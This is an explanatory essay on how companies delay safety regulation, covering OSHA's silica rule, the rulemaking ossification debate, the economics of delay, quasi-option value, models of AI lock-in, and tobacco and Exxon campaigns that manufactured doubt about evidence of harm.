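# How Industries Delay Regulation Until Products Are Locked In, and What This Means for AI

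## What strategic delay is and how long rules normally take

Years, sometimes decades, usually pass between the first good evidence that a product injures people and the day its makers must obey a rule about it, and the makers keep selling it in the meantime. Careful lawmaking accounts for part of that wait, but companies in tobacco, asbestos, lead, cars and other industries have also lengthened it on purpose by disputing evidence, suing regulators, asking higher governments to override local rules and getting deadlines moved. The United States and the European Union are now having similar fights over artificial intelligence, which changes far more in a year than cigarettes or cars ever did. Judging how much of a wait is deliberate requires precise terms and a sense of how long rules take when nobody is stalling.

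Strategic delay means trying to postpone a rule because the delay itself is valuable, whether or not the rule is eventually defeated. For example, a manufacturer might sue over a rule it expects the court to uphold, because each year of litigation is another year of unrestricted sales. The definition depends on purpose, so a company that sues because it thinks the regulator misread the science is not delaying strategically, even if its lawsuit postpones the rule for just as long.

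Entrenchment, or lock-in, is the growth of investment, habit, dependence and political support that makes a product harder to restrict later. For example, a city that has spent thirty years building suburbs with no shops or buses nearby cannot restrict driving as easily as it could have at the start. Entrenchment doesn't have to be planned, and it happens during innocent delays as well as deliberate ones.

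Preemption occurs when a higher government's law overrides a lower government's law. The higher government can set a floor, a minimum that lower governments may exceed, or a ceiling, which forbids them to go further. When the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, tightened its limit on silica dust in 2016, it set a floor. States with their own workplace safety programs had to adopt standards at least as effective and could choose stricter ones, according to the National Law Review's *OSHA moves forward sweeping silica rule*. Congress set a ceiling in 1965, when it barred states from requiring any health statement on cigarette packs beyond the federal warning.

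### The stages of a US safety rule

The silica rule is a good example because it moved slowly at several stages. Silica is the main ingredient of sand. Workers who cut stone or concrete breathe it in as dust, which scars the lungs and causes cancer.

A rule starts with evidence of harm. The Department of Labor highlighted the danger of silica in the 1930s after a wave of worker deaths, according to ISHN's *OSHA issues final silica rule*. In 1974 NIOSH, the federal research institute for workplace hazards, recommended a stricter exposure limit. Companies can slow this stage by disputing the studies or keeping their own data private. It can also take longer when a disease develops slowly.

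The next step is a statute that gives an agency the power to act. Legislators and anyone with influence over them can stall it. This step did not delay silica regulation, because Congress had already passed the Occupational Safety and Health Act in 1970.

The agency then has to write a proposed rule, the stage that accounted for most of the delay in the silica rule. Michael Silverstein (2012), a physician and former OSHA policy director, told a Senate committee that OSHA began work on a new silica standard in 1974 but did not put a draft before a small-business panel until 2003. Before proposing a standard, OSHA must assess the risk and show that compliance is technically and economically feasible in every industry affected. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that OSHA gathers the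 facts largely by visiting worksites, and generally only those where the employer agrees to a visit. Employers can therefore slow a rule by refusing visits.

The White House can also slow rulemaking. Its regulatory review office examines proposals likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more, and some that raise novel issues, according to Harvard EELP's *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025). The office received OSHA's silica proposal in February 2011. Truthout's *Forty Two Years Later OSHA OKs Rule Protecting Workers From Silica* reported that the office held the draft for two and a half years while meeting with opponents.

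Publishing the proposal opens a public comment period, which usually lasts 30 to 90 days. Anyone may ask for an extension. In September 2013 a coalition of construction trade associations requested 90 extra days on the silica proposal, and OSHA gave 47, according to the chronology in *Regulations & Requirements*. Safety+Health's *OSHA releases long-awaited final rule on silica* reports that the agency received more than 1,700 comments and heard from more than 200 stakeholders. OSHA had to review this input and revise the text before sending it back to the White House. It issued the final rule in March 2016, with the limit NIOSH had recommended 42 years earlier.

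Adversely affected parties then had 60 days to seek judicial review, which tests whether a rule is lawful. A court can strike a rule down, return it to the agency, or suspend it during the case. Employers, manufacturers and labor groups all challenged the silica standards, and a federal appeals court upheld them in December 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Respirable Crystalline Silica in the Workplace*. OSHA had projected that the standards would prevent 642 deaths a year.

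The final stage is the compliance date, when companies must start obeying the rule. It can fall long after adoption, and companies can lobby the agency or the legislature to move it. OSHA began enforcing the silica rule on construction sites in September 2017. Hydraulic fracturing companies had until June 2021 to install engineering controls, 47 years after the NIOSH recommendation.

In the European Union, more of the detail goes into the law itself. The European Commission proposes a text, and the European Parliament and the Council, where the member governments sit, must agree on it, so a company's best chance to slow a rule often comes during those negotiations. An EU regulation binds companies directly, whereas national parliaments must first turn a directive into national law. The law usually takes effect in stages, on dates set in the text, while the Commission and the European standards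 bodies work out technical details. If they run late, companies can cite the delay to argue for later dates. Companies have fewer chances to fight a rule in court, because they can challenge general EU legislation directly only in narrow circumstances.

### What GAO found about workplace standards

Silica was an extreme case, but OSHA is slow in general. GAO examined how long the agency took to issue its 58 significant safety and health standards from 1981 to 2010, counting from the first public announcement that it was working on each one. The quickest took 15 months and the slowest, a standard for scaffolds on construction sites, took about 19 years. The average was 93 months, or 7 years and 9 months, which is the figure Silverstein gave the Senate. More than a quarter of the standards took over ten years. On average, 39 of the 93 months came after OSHA had published its proposal.

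These averages cover only standards that OSHA finished. They exclude the silica standard, which was still pending in 2012, and a standard for the metal beryllium that staff had been working on since 2000. The wait for a typical hazard was probably longer than GAO's figure.

Officials and outside experts told GAO that OSHA's rulemaking was slow partly because Congress and successive presidents had added procedures since 1980, and partly because the agency's priorities shifted. Agency staff estimated that the small-business panels alone add about eight months, and that getting White House approval for an industry survey takes at least a year. The assistant secretaries who run OSHA typically stay about three years, less than half the time an average rulemaking takes, and new ones tend to bring new plans. In the late 1990s, OSHA delayed other standards by putting nearly 50 full-time staff, instead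 of the usual five, on an ergonomics standard that Congress then struck down.

The courts were the remaining cause. Judges may overturn most federal rules if they find them "arbitrary" or "capricious", but OSHA must meet the stricter test of "substantial evidence". In 1980 the Supreme Court threw out OSHA's limit on benzene because the agency had not established a "significant risk" to workers, and OSHA has generally run a quantitative risk assessment for each health standard since. OSHA tried to save time by setting limits for more than 400 air contaminants at once, but an appeals court struck down the whole package in 1992. Labor Department officials told GAO that the ruling discouraged them from combining standards again. A lawsuit against one rule can therefore slow work on later rules that nobody has challenged yet. Several experts told GAO that OSHA had developed a culture of trying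 to make its standards invulnerable in court, though OSHA officials denied aiming for "bulletproof" standards.

Silverstein thought the added procedure had improved OSHA's rules very little. The agency adopted each of its early rules on asbestos, coke oven emissions, arsenic, cotton dust and lead within one to four years, and he saw no evidence that they were less protective or less well supported than the slower rules that followed.

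Most of the causes GAO described would slow a rule even if every company cooperated. GAO does not list strategic delay by companies as a main cause, but it may still contribute, since companies bring many of the lawsuits and lobby for many of the procedures.

### Whether rulemaking has become too slow

Many American legal scholars hold that federal rulemaking has "ossified," meaning that courts, Congress and the White House have imposed so many requirements that agencies need years to issue a rule, or give up trying. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested this in a 2010 study of 14,495 rules that federal agencies began between 1988 and 2006, and found only weak support. Most of the rules took well under two years. Cary Coglianese, discussing the study in Jotwell, explained that rules that went through White House review finished sooner than comparable rules that did not, and that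 the review was associated with extra delay only in the minority that had already stalled for other reasons.

Two years later, Yackee and Yackee went further back in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, examining 2,718 rules that the Department of the Interior issued between 1950 and 1990. Rulemaking had slowed. Before 1976, the department finished about 90 percent of its proposals within a year. Afterwards, it finished about 65 percent within a year and took around two years to reach 90 percent. But only 17 proposals in the dataset took five years or more. The extra time may also have had some benefit. The average final rule from the National Park Service grew from 849 words to 4,014, partly because the agency had begun to answer public comments properly.

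Other counts have produced similar results. Johnson (2008), in *Ossification's Demise*, found that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) generally finished its 2001 to 2005 rules within a year and a half to two years, and that the heaviest procedural requirements did not add much time. The libertarian Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* reported a median of 401 days from first notice to final rule.

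In *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, the legal scholar Richard Pierce (2012) replied to the Interior Department study. He objected first that Yackee and Yackee had measured from the published proposal. By then an agency has often done most of its work, because courts reject final rules that stray too far from what the agency proposed. He cited a study of 90 EPA rulemakings on toxic air pollution, which averaged four years before the proposal and a year and a half after it. The silica rule is an even starker example, because it took two and a half years when measured from its proposal, which is less than OSHA's average.

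He also objected to the mix of rules. Agencies conduct thousands of rulemakings a year, most of them uncontroversial, but the ossification thesis concerns only the hundred or so with large economic stakes. An average across all rules can easily hide delays in that small group. Suppose agencies issue 3,000 rules in a year, of which 2,900 take one year each and 100 contested ones take eight. The average is about 1.2 years and the median is one. If the contested rules slow to sixteen years, the average rises only to 1.5 years and the median doesn't change.

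Pierce's argument has weaknesses. He did not claim to be neutral, and he acknowledged that nobody had systematically studied a large set of high-stakes rules. Most of the evidence came from studies of one or a few rulemakings. His objection to when studies start timing is weaker against the 2010 study, because Yackee and Yackee also measured from the earlier advance notices and got similar results. Johnson's finding about heavy procedures also fits poorly with Pierce's argument, although Johnson warned that the EPA might look quick because it was avoiding its most contentious rules.

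Both sides can be right about the rules they counted. The hundred high-stakes rules are the better comparison for a safety rule that a large industry opposes, and even the skeptics report longer times for rules like these. The Cato Institute gave 2.5 years as typical for a significant rule from the EPA's air office, and noted that OSHA moves very deliberately because it expects industry to push back. Johnson found that opponents challenged 75 percent of the EPA's economically significant rules in court. Five years is therefore unremarkable for a contested US safety rule, and the length alone is little evidence that anyone stalled it.

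### Agencies that set their own pace

Agencies also delay their own rules. In a 2017 study in the *Journal of Politics*, Rachel Augustine Potter, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, analyzed more than 11,000 rules from 150 federal bureaus. Rules moved significantly more slowly when the president, Congress or the courts were more inclined to disagree with the agency writing them, and the complexity of the rules did not explain the pattern. Agencies "slow-roll" a rule when the political climate is hostile, hoping it will improve, and "fast-track" a rule when the climate is friendly, to get it settled.

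This complicates blaming companies for a slow rule, because the agency may be holding the rule back to protect it. Yet a company that turns a few committee chairs against a rule may cause the same delay without filing anything with the agency, and the public record would show only that the agency was slow. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* lists capture by special interests among the possible reasons for delay, along with administrative error and mismanagement. These causes can be hard to tell apart from outside the agency.

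### Telling strategic delay from ordinary slowness

Internal documents are the best evidence of strategic delay because they can record a company's purpose directly. If a company values a lawsuit in a memo by the months of sales it will preserve, the purpose is hard to dispute. Such documents seldom surface in time to help, because a court usually has to order the company to hand them over, years after the dispute.

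Without documents that show a company's purpose, one has to infer it from conduct. US drug regulators have a detailed method for doing this, although the delay they look for is in the approval of a competing product, not in a safety rule. Anyone may petition the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to delay a generic drug on scientific grounds, and the maker of the brand-name original profits from every month the generic stays off the market. In September 2019 guidance, the FDA listed signs that a petitioner mainly wants delay. The petitioner may have held back its information for an unreasonably long time, or filed just before the first date on which the agency could approve the generic. The petition may contain little or no data, or repeat a question the agency has already answered. The agency also considers whether the petitioner ignored an earlier invitation to comment, and whether it wants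 rivals to meet stricter standards than its own product does. Petitioners must certify when they first learned of the information they rely on, and who paid them to file.

Even with these tools, the agency rarely finds that delay was a petition's main purpose. The FDA's *Fifteenth Annual Report on Delays in Approvals of Applications* lists one such finding in fiscal year 2022 and none the year before. Of the 262 petitions the agency resolved from 2008 to 2022, it denied 71 percent outright but granted about a quarter at least in part. A denial is poor evidence that the petitioner acted in bad faith, and a regulator that dismissed every objection as a stalling tactic would have missed some valid ones.

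The same caution applies to safety rules. A lawsuit alone is weak evidence that a group wants delay. Labor groups also sued over the silica standards, and they almost certainly didn't want the dust limit postponed. The construction coalition's request for 90 more days is ambiguous, since the rule was long and technical and its members had real costs to work out. A series of objections is better evidence than any single one. Suppose an industry says that dust can't be measured at the proposed limit, and then, after the agency shows that laboratories do this routinely, says that the limit would cost too much. It may sincerely believe both objections. If it goes on to raise a third and a fourth that it could have raised at the start, and asks for a new study each time, it is probably trying to delay the rule.

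The FDA considers a petitioner's motive separately from the petition's merit. It may dismiss a petition summarily only if the petitioner mainly wanted delay and the petition raises no valid scientific or regulatory issue on its face. A company can want delay and also be right about a flaw in a rule. The agency then has to fix the flaw, which gives the company extra months.

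## Why delay can pay even when a company expects to lose

A company that expects to lose a fight over a rule can still gain by starting one, because what it saves while the fight goes on can be far larger than its legal bill. *Suing the SEC* (Rose, 2026) sets out the usual reasoning for companies deciding whether to sue the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets. The expected benefit of a lawsuit is the probability of winning multiplied by the costs that a win would spare the company. By this reasoning, a company with almost no chance of winning should save its legal fees. But Rose mostly ignores the time value of money, for simplicity, and does not count what the company saves during the fight.

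### The value of a postponed rule

Suppose a rule would reduce a company's profit by π dollars a year while in force. If the company delays the rule by T years, it keeps π dollars in each of those years. After that, it pays the same costs it would have paid without the delay, so its gain comes only from the T years of delay.

Money that arrives later is worth less, because the company can't invest it in the meantime. At a discount rate of r, a dollar that arrives t years from now is worth e^(−rt) dollars today. Adding up the savings over T years gives the value of the delay:

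π(1 − e^(−rT))/r

The company then subtracts whatever it spent to get the delay.

In a hypothetical case, a rule would cost a company $1 billion a year, and the company delays it for three years with a lawsuit it eventually loses. The delay saves the company $3 billion, or about $2.7 billion at a discount rate of 8 percent. If the legal fees are $50 million, the savings are more than fifty times the fees, and a delay of about 18 days would have been enough to cover them.

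A lawsuit doesn't guarantee a delay, since a rule can remain in force while the court considers it. Dan Farber, a law professor at Berkeley, wrote in Legal Planet's *Why Does Industry Always Attack New Rules?* (2016) that the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many of these challenges, rarely grants stays, which suspend a rule during the case. Industry often spends millions on lawyers and gets nothing. But in the example, the lawsuit is worth filing if it has a 2 percent chance of producing the three-year delay. The annual cost of the rule matters more than the odds of a delay. If the rule cost only $10 million a year, the delay would be worth $27 million, and a $50 million lawsuit would lose money even if it produced the delay.

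The example also assumes that the cost recurs every year. When most of the cost is a single investment, such as new filters for a factory, delay only lets the company pay later. Postponing a one-time cost of $1 billion by three years saves about $213 million.

### The chance of escaping for good

The rule may also become politically impossible during the delay. A new administration may drop it, or so many people may come to depend on the product that legislators are no longer willing to restrict it. If the risk of this accumulates at a continuous rate of 10 percent a year, the chance that it happens within three years is 1 − e^(−0.3), or about 26 percent.

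If the rule is dropped during the delay, the company keeps saving $1 billion a year indefinitely after the third year. Those later savings are worth about $9.8 billion today, so a 26 percent chance of getting them is worth about $2.5 billion. Adding the $2.7 billion from the delay itself gives about $5.2 billion. The general formula for this total is π(1 − e^(−(r+h)T))/r, where π is the annual saving, r is the discount rate, h is the annual hazard of the rule being dropped, and T is the length of the delay in years.

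| Illustrative assumptions | Delay alone | Delay plus chance of escape |
| --- | --- | --- |
| π = $1 billion, r = 8%, T = 3 years, h = 10% | $2.7 billion | $5.2 billion |
| Same, but r = 4% | $2.8 billion | $8.6 billion |
| Same, but r = 12% | $2.5 billion | $4.0 billion |
| Same, but h = 2% | $2.7 billion | $3.2 billion |
| Same, but h = 20% | $2.7 billion | $7.1 billion |
| Same, but T = 1 year | $1.0 billion | $2.1 billion |

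The discount rate hardly affects the value of the delay alone, but it greatly affects the value of possible escape, because most of those savings lie far in the future. The hazard matters about as much, and nobody can measure it well in advance. The total also rests on the generous assumption that the savings last forever, and it would fall to about $4.1 billion if the product became obsolete ten years after the delay ended. Delay can also backfire if a disaster during those three years leads to a permanent rule costing twice as much. A 26 percent chance of that would cancel the gain from possible escape.

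The annual cost π is hard to know from outside the company. Farber noted on Legal Planet that companies often tell courts a rule would be catastrophic while telling investors it won't be a problem. Studies that later compared the government's cost estimates with actual costs found that the estimates were, on average, either about right or too high. Anyone who takes π from an industry's public statements will probably overestimate what delay is worth to that industry.

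A dispute over credit card late fees gives some idea of how much delay can be worth. In March 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau cut the late fee that issuers could safely charge to $8, from $30 for a first missed payment and $41 for later ones, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Abandons Credit Card Late Fee Rule* (2025). Banking groups sued, and a judge blocked the rule that May. A bureau spokesman said cardholders would pay $800 million in late fees for every month of delay, as ABA Journal's *Federal judge halts new US rules limiting credit card late fees* reported. The rule stayed blocked for eleven months, until the bureau, under new leadership, agreed with the banks to have the judge throw it out. By the spokesman's estimate, those eleven months were worth almost $9 billion in fees, though the estimate came from a party to the case and fees are not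 pure profit.

The banks had a strong case and did not look sure to lose. In December 2024 the judge found that the rule "clearly violates" the statute. But the original injunction rested on an appeals court ruling about the bureau's funding that the Supreme Court later reversed, according to Kilpatrick Townsend's *CFPB Credit Card Late Fee Rule Vacated by Banking Trade Group Lawsuit*. The banks kept the benefit of the delay even though its first legal basis had failed.

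### Running out the clock in state legislatures

A company can sometimes delay a law by a year by stalling the bill for a few weeks. Most US state legislatures meet for only part of the year, and a bill that misses the end of the session may have to wait for the next one. If the bill would cost a company $1 billion a year, a one-year delay saves it about $960 million in present value, at the same 8 percent discount rate.

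Casey Mock, a former Amazon lobbyist who now teaches at Duke University, described this kind of stalling in *Silicon Valley Found a Cure for Accountability. It Takes Six Months*, a November 2025 opinion piece in his newsletter, Tomorrow's Mess. When Amazon disliked a bill, he wrote, his "surest play" was "throwing sand in the gears" until the legislative process stopped. State legislators have few staff and must pass a budget before they go home, usually by May or early June, so they drop whatever takes too long. Mock argued that AI companies were counting on this and only had to hold off state bills until the 2026 sessions ended. After that, he expected the midterm elections to take priority and AI products to become harder to restrict.

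Mock's account is useful because lobbyists rarely describe their methods so openly, but it is one participant's testimony in a piece urging states to regulate. He did not name the bills he had stalled or explain how he stalled them. His remarks about sessions ending were about AI companies, not his own work at Amazon. Bloomberg Government's *NY Lawmakers Set for Breakneck Legislative Clash With Lobbyists* provides independent evidence of the time pressure. It described New York legislators facing hundreds of bills in the last week of a session, when opponents could debate each one for up to four hours. Some of the most controversial bills were at risk of being dropped.

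### What makes delay less attractive

Delay does not always pay as well as it does in the example, since many industries don't fight every expensive rule. Parrillo (2025), in *Administrative Law as a Choice of Business Strategy*, searched federal court dockets from 2013 to 2021 for lawsuits that industries brought against their health and safety regulators. Power, coal mining and trucking companies sued routinely. One association of power companies filed 22 lawsuits against the EPA between 2013 and 2017. Airlines, automakers, drugmakers and meat processors hardly ever sued over safety restrictions.

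Parrillo found that companies rarely sued an agency when they needed its goodwill for many future decisions and it was protecting their own customers. An airline that sued over a safety rule might frighten passengers. A coal company doesn't have that worry, because mine safety rules protect its workers rather than its customers, and a lawyer for mining companies told Parrillo that suing is "just not as difficult a decision to make." Companies can also change their minds about what customers want. Automakers long believed that safety didn't sell, but they became much more cooperative around 1990. By the same reasoning, an AI company should hesitate more to fight a rule that protects its users than one that protects bystanders.

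However, an industry that files few lawsuits may still oppose its rules. Parrillo suggests that companies worried about their image may put more effort into quieter methods, such as asking members of Congress to pressure the agency. Employers who challenge workplace safety rules often act through trade associations, partly so that their workers won't see them as opposed to safety.

Associations also let companies share the cost of a lawsuit. If one company wins a delay, its competitors benefit without paying, which Rose counts as a cost of suing. Suppose the $1 billion a year in the example were spread evenly over 50 companies. Each would gain about $53 million from a three-year delay, barely more than the $50 million it would pay to sue alone. If all 50 split the bill equally, each would pay $1 million.

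Liability can make delay expensive, because people the product injures in the meantime may sue. If each year of unrestricted sales brought claims worth $600 million in today's money, the company in the example would keep only 40 percent of its gain. But at an 8 percent discount rate, a dollar of damages due in twenty years costs a company only about 20 cents today, so liability is a weak deterrent when a disease develops slowly. It could be a stronger deterrent for companies that can't buy insurance against it. According to Tomorrow's Mess, AIG and two other insurers have sought permission to exclude liability for products that use AI.

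Injury lawsuits can also expose a company's internal documents. A challenge to a rule seldom does, because the court normally works from the record the agency compiled. A company that keeps selling a dangerous product therefore takes a risk that isn't in its budget for fighting the rule. Documents showing that it knew about the danger can lead to larger damages and stricter laws.

Delay also hurts companies by prolonging uncertainty about the rules. A power company deciding whether to build a plant that will run for thirty years wants to know which pollution limits will apply, and a lawsuit delays the answer. An opinion piece in American Banker, *Banks' increasing willingness to sue their regulators might backfire*, argued that banks depend on predictability, and that the problems behind an unpopular rule tend to come back worse after banks defeat it.

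Managers may not weigh these costs as shareholders would. Rose expects managers to sue too rarely, because their careers depend on one company while investors can spread their risks over many. Farber thought managers might sue too often, since executives and trade associations get credit for fighting while shareholders hardly notice the legal fees. If Farber is right, some hopeless lawsuits are meant to show loyalty to the industry, and the delay they cause is a side effect.

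### Why some companies want rules early

For some companies π is negative, so a delay costs them money. In 2016 industry welcomed new fuel efficiency standards for heavy trucks, partly because the fuel savings were much larger than the extra cost of the trucks.

A company can also profit from a rule that hurts its competitors more. Parrillo reports that power companies in the northeastern United States left an association that was fighting the EPA in the late 1990s, as it became clear that lax rules favored plants in the Midwest and South whose pollution blew toward the Northeast. During the first Trump administration, companies with cleaner plants sued the EPA for repealing restrictions. One of them, Consolidated Edison, challenged the repeal of the Clean Power Plan, which would have limited carbon emissions from power plants but never took effect.

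Large companies may favor rules that small ones can't afford. If required testing costs every company $20 million a year, a company with $10 billion in sales spends 0.2 percent of its revenue on it, while one with $50 million in sales spends 40 percent. Early rules can also reassure customers. Drugmakers resisted strong regulation in the 1960s and 1970s, but by the 1980s they had learned to use the FDA's approval as evidence that their products were safe and effective.

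These motives make a company's public support for regulation hard to interpret. The company may want a rule because the rule is good or because it will burden someone else. It may also support regulation in general while trying to delay the rule that would cost it the most.

### When waiting is the better policy

A delay that profits a company can also be good for the public. Suppose a government is considering a rule that would cost $10 billion, and can't recover the money once it has imposed the rule. The product is equally likely to be harmless or to do $30 billion of damage, $3 billion of it in the first year. Research will show which in a year. Acting now has an expected net benefit of $5 billion, which is half of $30 billion minus the cost of the rule. If the government waits, it spends the $10 billion only if the product turns out to be harmful. It would then prevent the remaining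 $27 billion of damage, for a net benefit of $17 billion. Since there is a 50% chance of this, waiting has an expected net benefit of $8.5 billion, which is $3.5 billion more than acting now.

Economists call this advantage quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible action, and traces it to Claude Henry and to Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Arrow and Fisher wrote about developing wild land. Since damming a valley destroys it for good and waiting keeps both choices open, there is a reason to delay building until people know more about what the valley is worth.

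Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, applied this reasoning to rules as well. A power plant that installs equipment to clean its smoke can't get the money back if the smoke turns out to be harmless. In the simplest version of his model, where the whole cost of a policy is irrecoverable, the policy is justified only if the harm exceeds the level that an ordinary cost-benefit test would require. The more unpredictable the harm, the larger the margin. With a discount rate of 4 percent, no expected trend in the harm, and unpredictable changes of about 20 percent a year, the required level is twice the ordinary level. With changes of about 40 percent a year, it is 3.7 times the ordinary level.

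This is the best argument a company can make for more time, and it holds whatever the company's motives. An early rule may also outlast the reasons for it. Companies that have already paid to comply may oppose repeal, because it would let new competitors avoid the same expense. Winter and Bullock warn in *Radical Optionality* that governments that regulate AI too early risk locking in poorly designed rules. One alternative is to let companies proceed and make them pay for any damage, which the economist Joshua Gans found works better than advance restrictions in many scenarios.

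But waiting only has this value if somebody learns something in the meantime. Three years of litigation over an agency's legal authority produce no evidence about whether a product is dangerous. A company that keeps its safety data private can also prevent the learning that would justify the wait. Manufactured uncertainty, meaning doubt that an interested party creates or exaggerates, makes the harm look less predictable. A government following Pindyck's reasoning would then require a higher level of harm before acting, even though waiting would bring no better information.

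### When the harm is hard to undo

In the example of the $10 billion rule, waiting was better partly because only $3 billion of damage would occur in the first year. The government should act at once if the first year's damage were more than $10 billion, or if it could repeal an unnecessary rule and recover most of the cost. If it could recover $8 billion of the $10 billion, acting now would be worth $9 billion, slightly more than waiting. Pindyck describes the same conflict between costs that a government can't recover, which favor waiting, and damage that it can't repair, which favors acting early. The balance depends on the kind and amount of uncertainty.

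*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies the second half of this argument to technologies such as generative AI. In its model, each sector of the economy uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, which do more damage the more capable it is. Some sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back to the old one. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of schools, which might not be able to remove language models even after it became clear that they harmed learning.

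A planner acting for society adopts the technology in a sector only when the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss. The expected loss is the chance of a disaster in the near future, multiplied by the chance of being stuck with the technology and by the long-run loss if that happens. As time passes without a disaster, the planner becomes more confident that none is coming and adopts the technology in more sectors.

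In their numerical example, there is a 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming. If one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average, causes damage worth one to five times a sector's output, and leaves half of the sectors that adopted the technology unable to switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, the planner's estimate of the risk falls from 20 percent to about 8 percent. If the old technology improves at 2 percent a year and the new one at 2.6 percent, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one improves at 3.8 percent, full adoption should take almost 60 years.

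In the model, faster improvement justifies slower adoption only when the technology's potential damage is large compared with what it produces. One reason is that the potential damage grows along with the technology's abilities. The other is that with faster growth, more of the benefit lies in the distant future, so a short delay at the start gives up a smaller share of it. When the damage would be small, faster improvement justifies faster adoption. The 60-year figure comes from an extreme case, in which the 3.8 percent growth rate almost equals the model's 4 percent discount rate.

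In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies adopt a technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Delaying a rule therefore harms the public beyond the damage done during the delay, since more sectors may become unable to stop using the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use, or barring it from the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough. Arrow and Fisher's argument about building on wild land then applies to the product, and it is the company that should wait for better information.

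The model has important limits, and the paper urges caution in interpreting its conclusions. The model assumes that society learns about the danger at the same speed however widely people use the technology. If early use teaches people how to make it safe, trying it in a few sectors may be better than holding back everywhere. Faster adoption may also be best if regulation can prevent misuse directly. The periods of 40 and 60 years depend on guesses about the size and likelihood of a disaster, so they are poor guides to how long any real restriction should last. The stronger result is that a government should not treat unrestricted sales as the cautious default when it may be unable to reverse the damage.

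Winter and Bullock propose a way to keep both choices open. Governments would avoid heavy restrictions on AI for now, but they would require companies to report on their most advanced systems, protect employees who disclose dangers, and build up the ability to test models before release. Winter and Bullock expect the burden on companies to be negligible. If so, companies would save little on the measures themselves by delaying them. But they could still gain a great deal, because a government that lacks the information and staff to regulate will take longer to write the expensive rules that come later.

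## Creating doubt about evidence of harm

A company can delay regulation by making the existing evidence of harm look weaker than it is, because a government has reason to wait when better evidence is coming. US cigarette makers began doing this in the 1950s. Theirs is the best-known case of manufactured uncertainty because lawsuits later exposed their internal documents.

### The cigarette makers' campaign

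In December 1952 *Reader's Digest*, then the most widely circulated publication in the world, ran an article called "Cancer by the Carton." The next year, doctors at Sloan-Kettering Memorial Hospital showed that mice painted with cigarette tar developed cancer, and national newspapers reported the finding. According to *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018), the heads of six major tobacco companies responded by hiring the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton. In December 1953 they met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and agreed to answer the findings with their own research.

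In 1954 the tobacco industry published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers," which called public health a "basic responsibility," and set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee under a prominent geneticist, C. C. Little. The committee officially supported research on smoking and health, but it mainly found, funded and promoted work that contradicted the growing consensus that smoking kills. That year it sent a pamphlet questioning the evidence to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers.

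Tobacco companies could delay regulation without proving that cigarettes were safe. As long as the question looked open, they could call for more research, and legislators had a respectable reason to wait. But the industry's own research had already linked smoking to health risks, so historians can say that the industry manufactured the uncertainty rather than merely sharing it.

The time the campaign gained is harder to estimate. Weatherall and colleagues point out that many doctors and legislators were themselves attached to smoking, and that the industry gave politicians a lot of money. Tobacco policy might have changed slowly even without the committee.

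### Exxon's projections and its public statements

Oil companies also studied their product's effects privately. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes searched 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers by scientists at Exxon and its successor ExxonMobil for temperature projections. They found 16 projections in 12 of these documents and papers, dating from 1977 to 2003, and compared them with the warming that followed.

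Ten of the 16 projections, or 63 percent, matched the observed warming within the margin of error. Some of the 16 were high- and low-emission versions of a single forecast, and counting each graph or table only once gave ten of 12, or 83 percent. On average, the company's scientists projected 0.20 ± 0.04°C of warming per decade, statistically the same as academic and government scientists did.

Supran and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, where 100 percent is a perfect match and zero is no better than predicting no warming. The company's projections averaged 67 percent. Those that NASA's James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 percent.

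Exxon's scientists had also predicted that human-caused warming would become detectable around the year 2000, give or take five years. In 2000 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that there was not "a sufficient scientific understanding of climate change" to make reasonable predictions. In a 2005 television interview he suggested that sunspots and the wobble of the Earth might be responsible for warming. In 2013 his successor, Rex Tillerson, still described the main causes of climate change as uncertain.

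The accuracy of the early projections is weaker evidence of bad faith than it may seem, because nobody in 1982 could know which forecasts would turn out right, and an executive who read them then could honestly have had doubts. Such doubt was much less plausible by 2005, when the company's own scientists had been getting similar results for over twenty years. Exxon didn't keep all of this research secret, since five of the 12 documents were published papers, but what its executives told the public contradicted what its scientists wrote. Two of the three researchers have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies, so they are not neutral, but anyone can check the projections against the temperature record.

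### Paying for research that points elsewhere

A company can weaken the case against its product by funding sound research on other causes of the same harm. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor et al., 2025) describes how the tobacco industry promoted studies of asbestos as a cause of lung cancer, and how Coca-Cola has funded extensive research linking obesity to lack of exercise. According to *How Silicon Valley Uses Big Tobacco, Pharma, and Oil Tactics* (Jones and Sunderland, 2025), some tobacco-funded work blamed pet birds for lung cancer. Asbestos does cause lung cancer, and scientists could study it in good faith. But the more causes legislators hear about, the easier it is to persuade them to wait for more research before regulating cigarettes.

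Funding can also influence a field without anyone telling a scientist what to write. If a company funds researchers whose views already suit it, those researchers will publish more, win promotion and become more prominent. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this "industrial selection."

*Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) compared the conclusions of 106 review articles from 1980 to 1995 with their authors' industry ties. Authors with tobacco industry affiliations concluded that passive smoking was not harmful in about 94 percent of their reviews, compared with 13 percent for other authors, a difference of about seven times. BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reported that affiliated authors were "88 times more likely" to reach that conclusion, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

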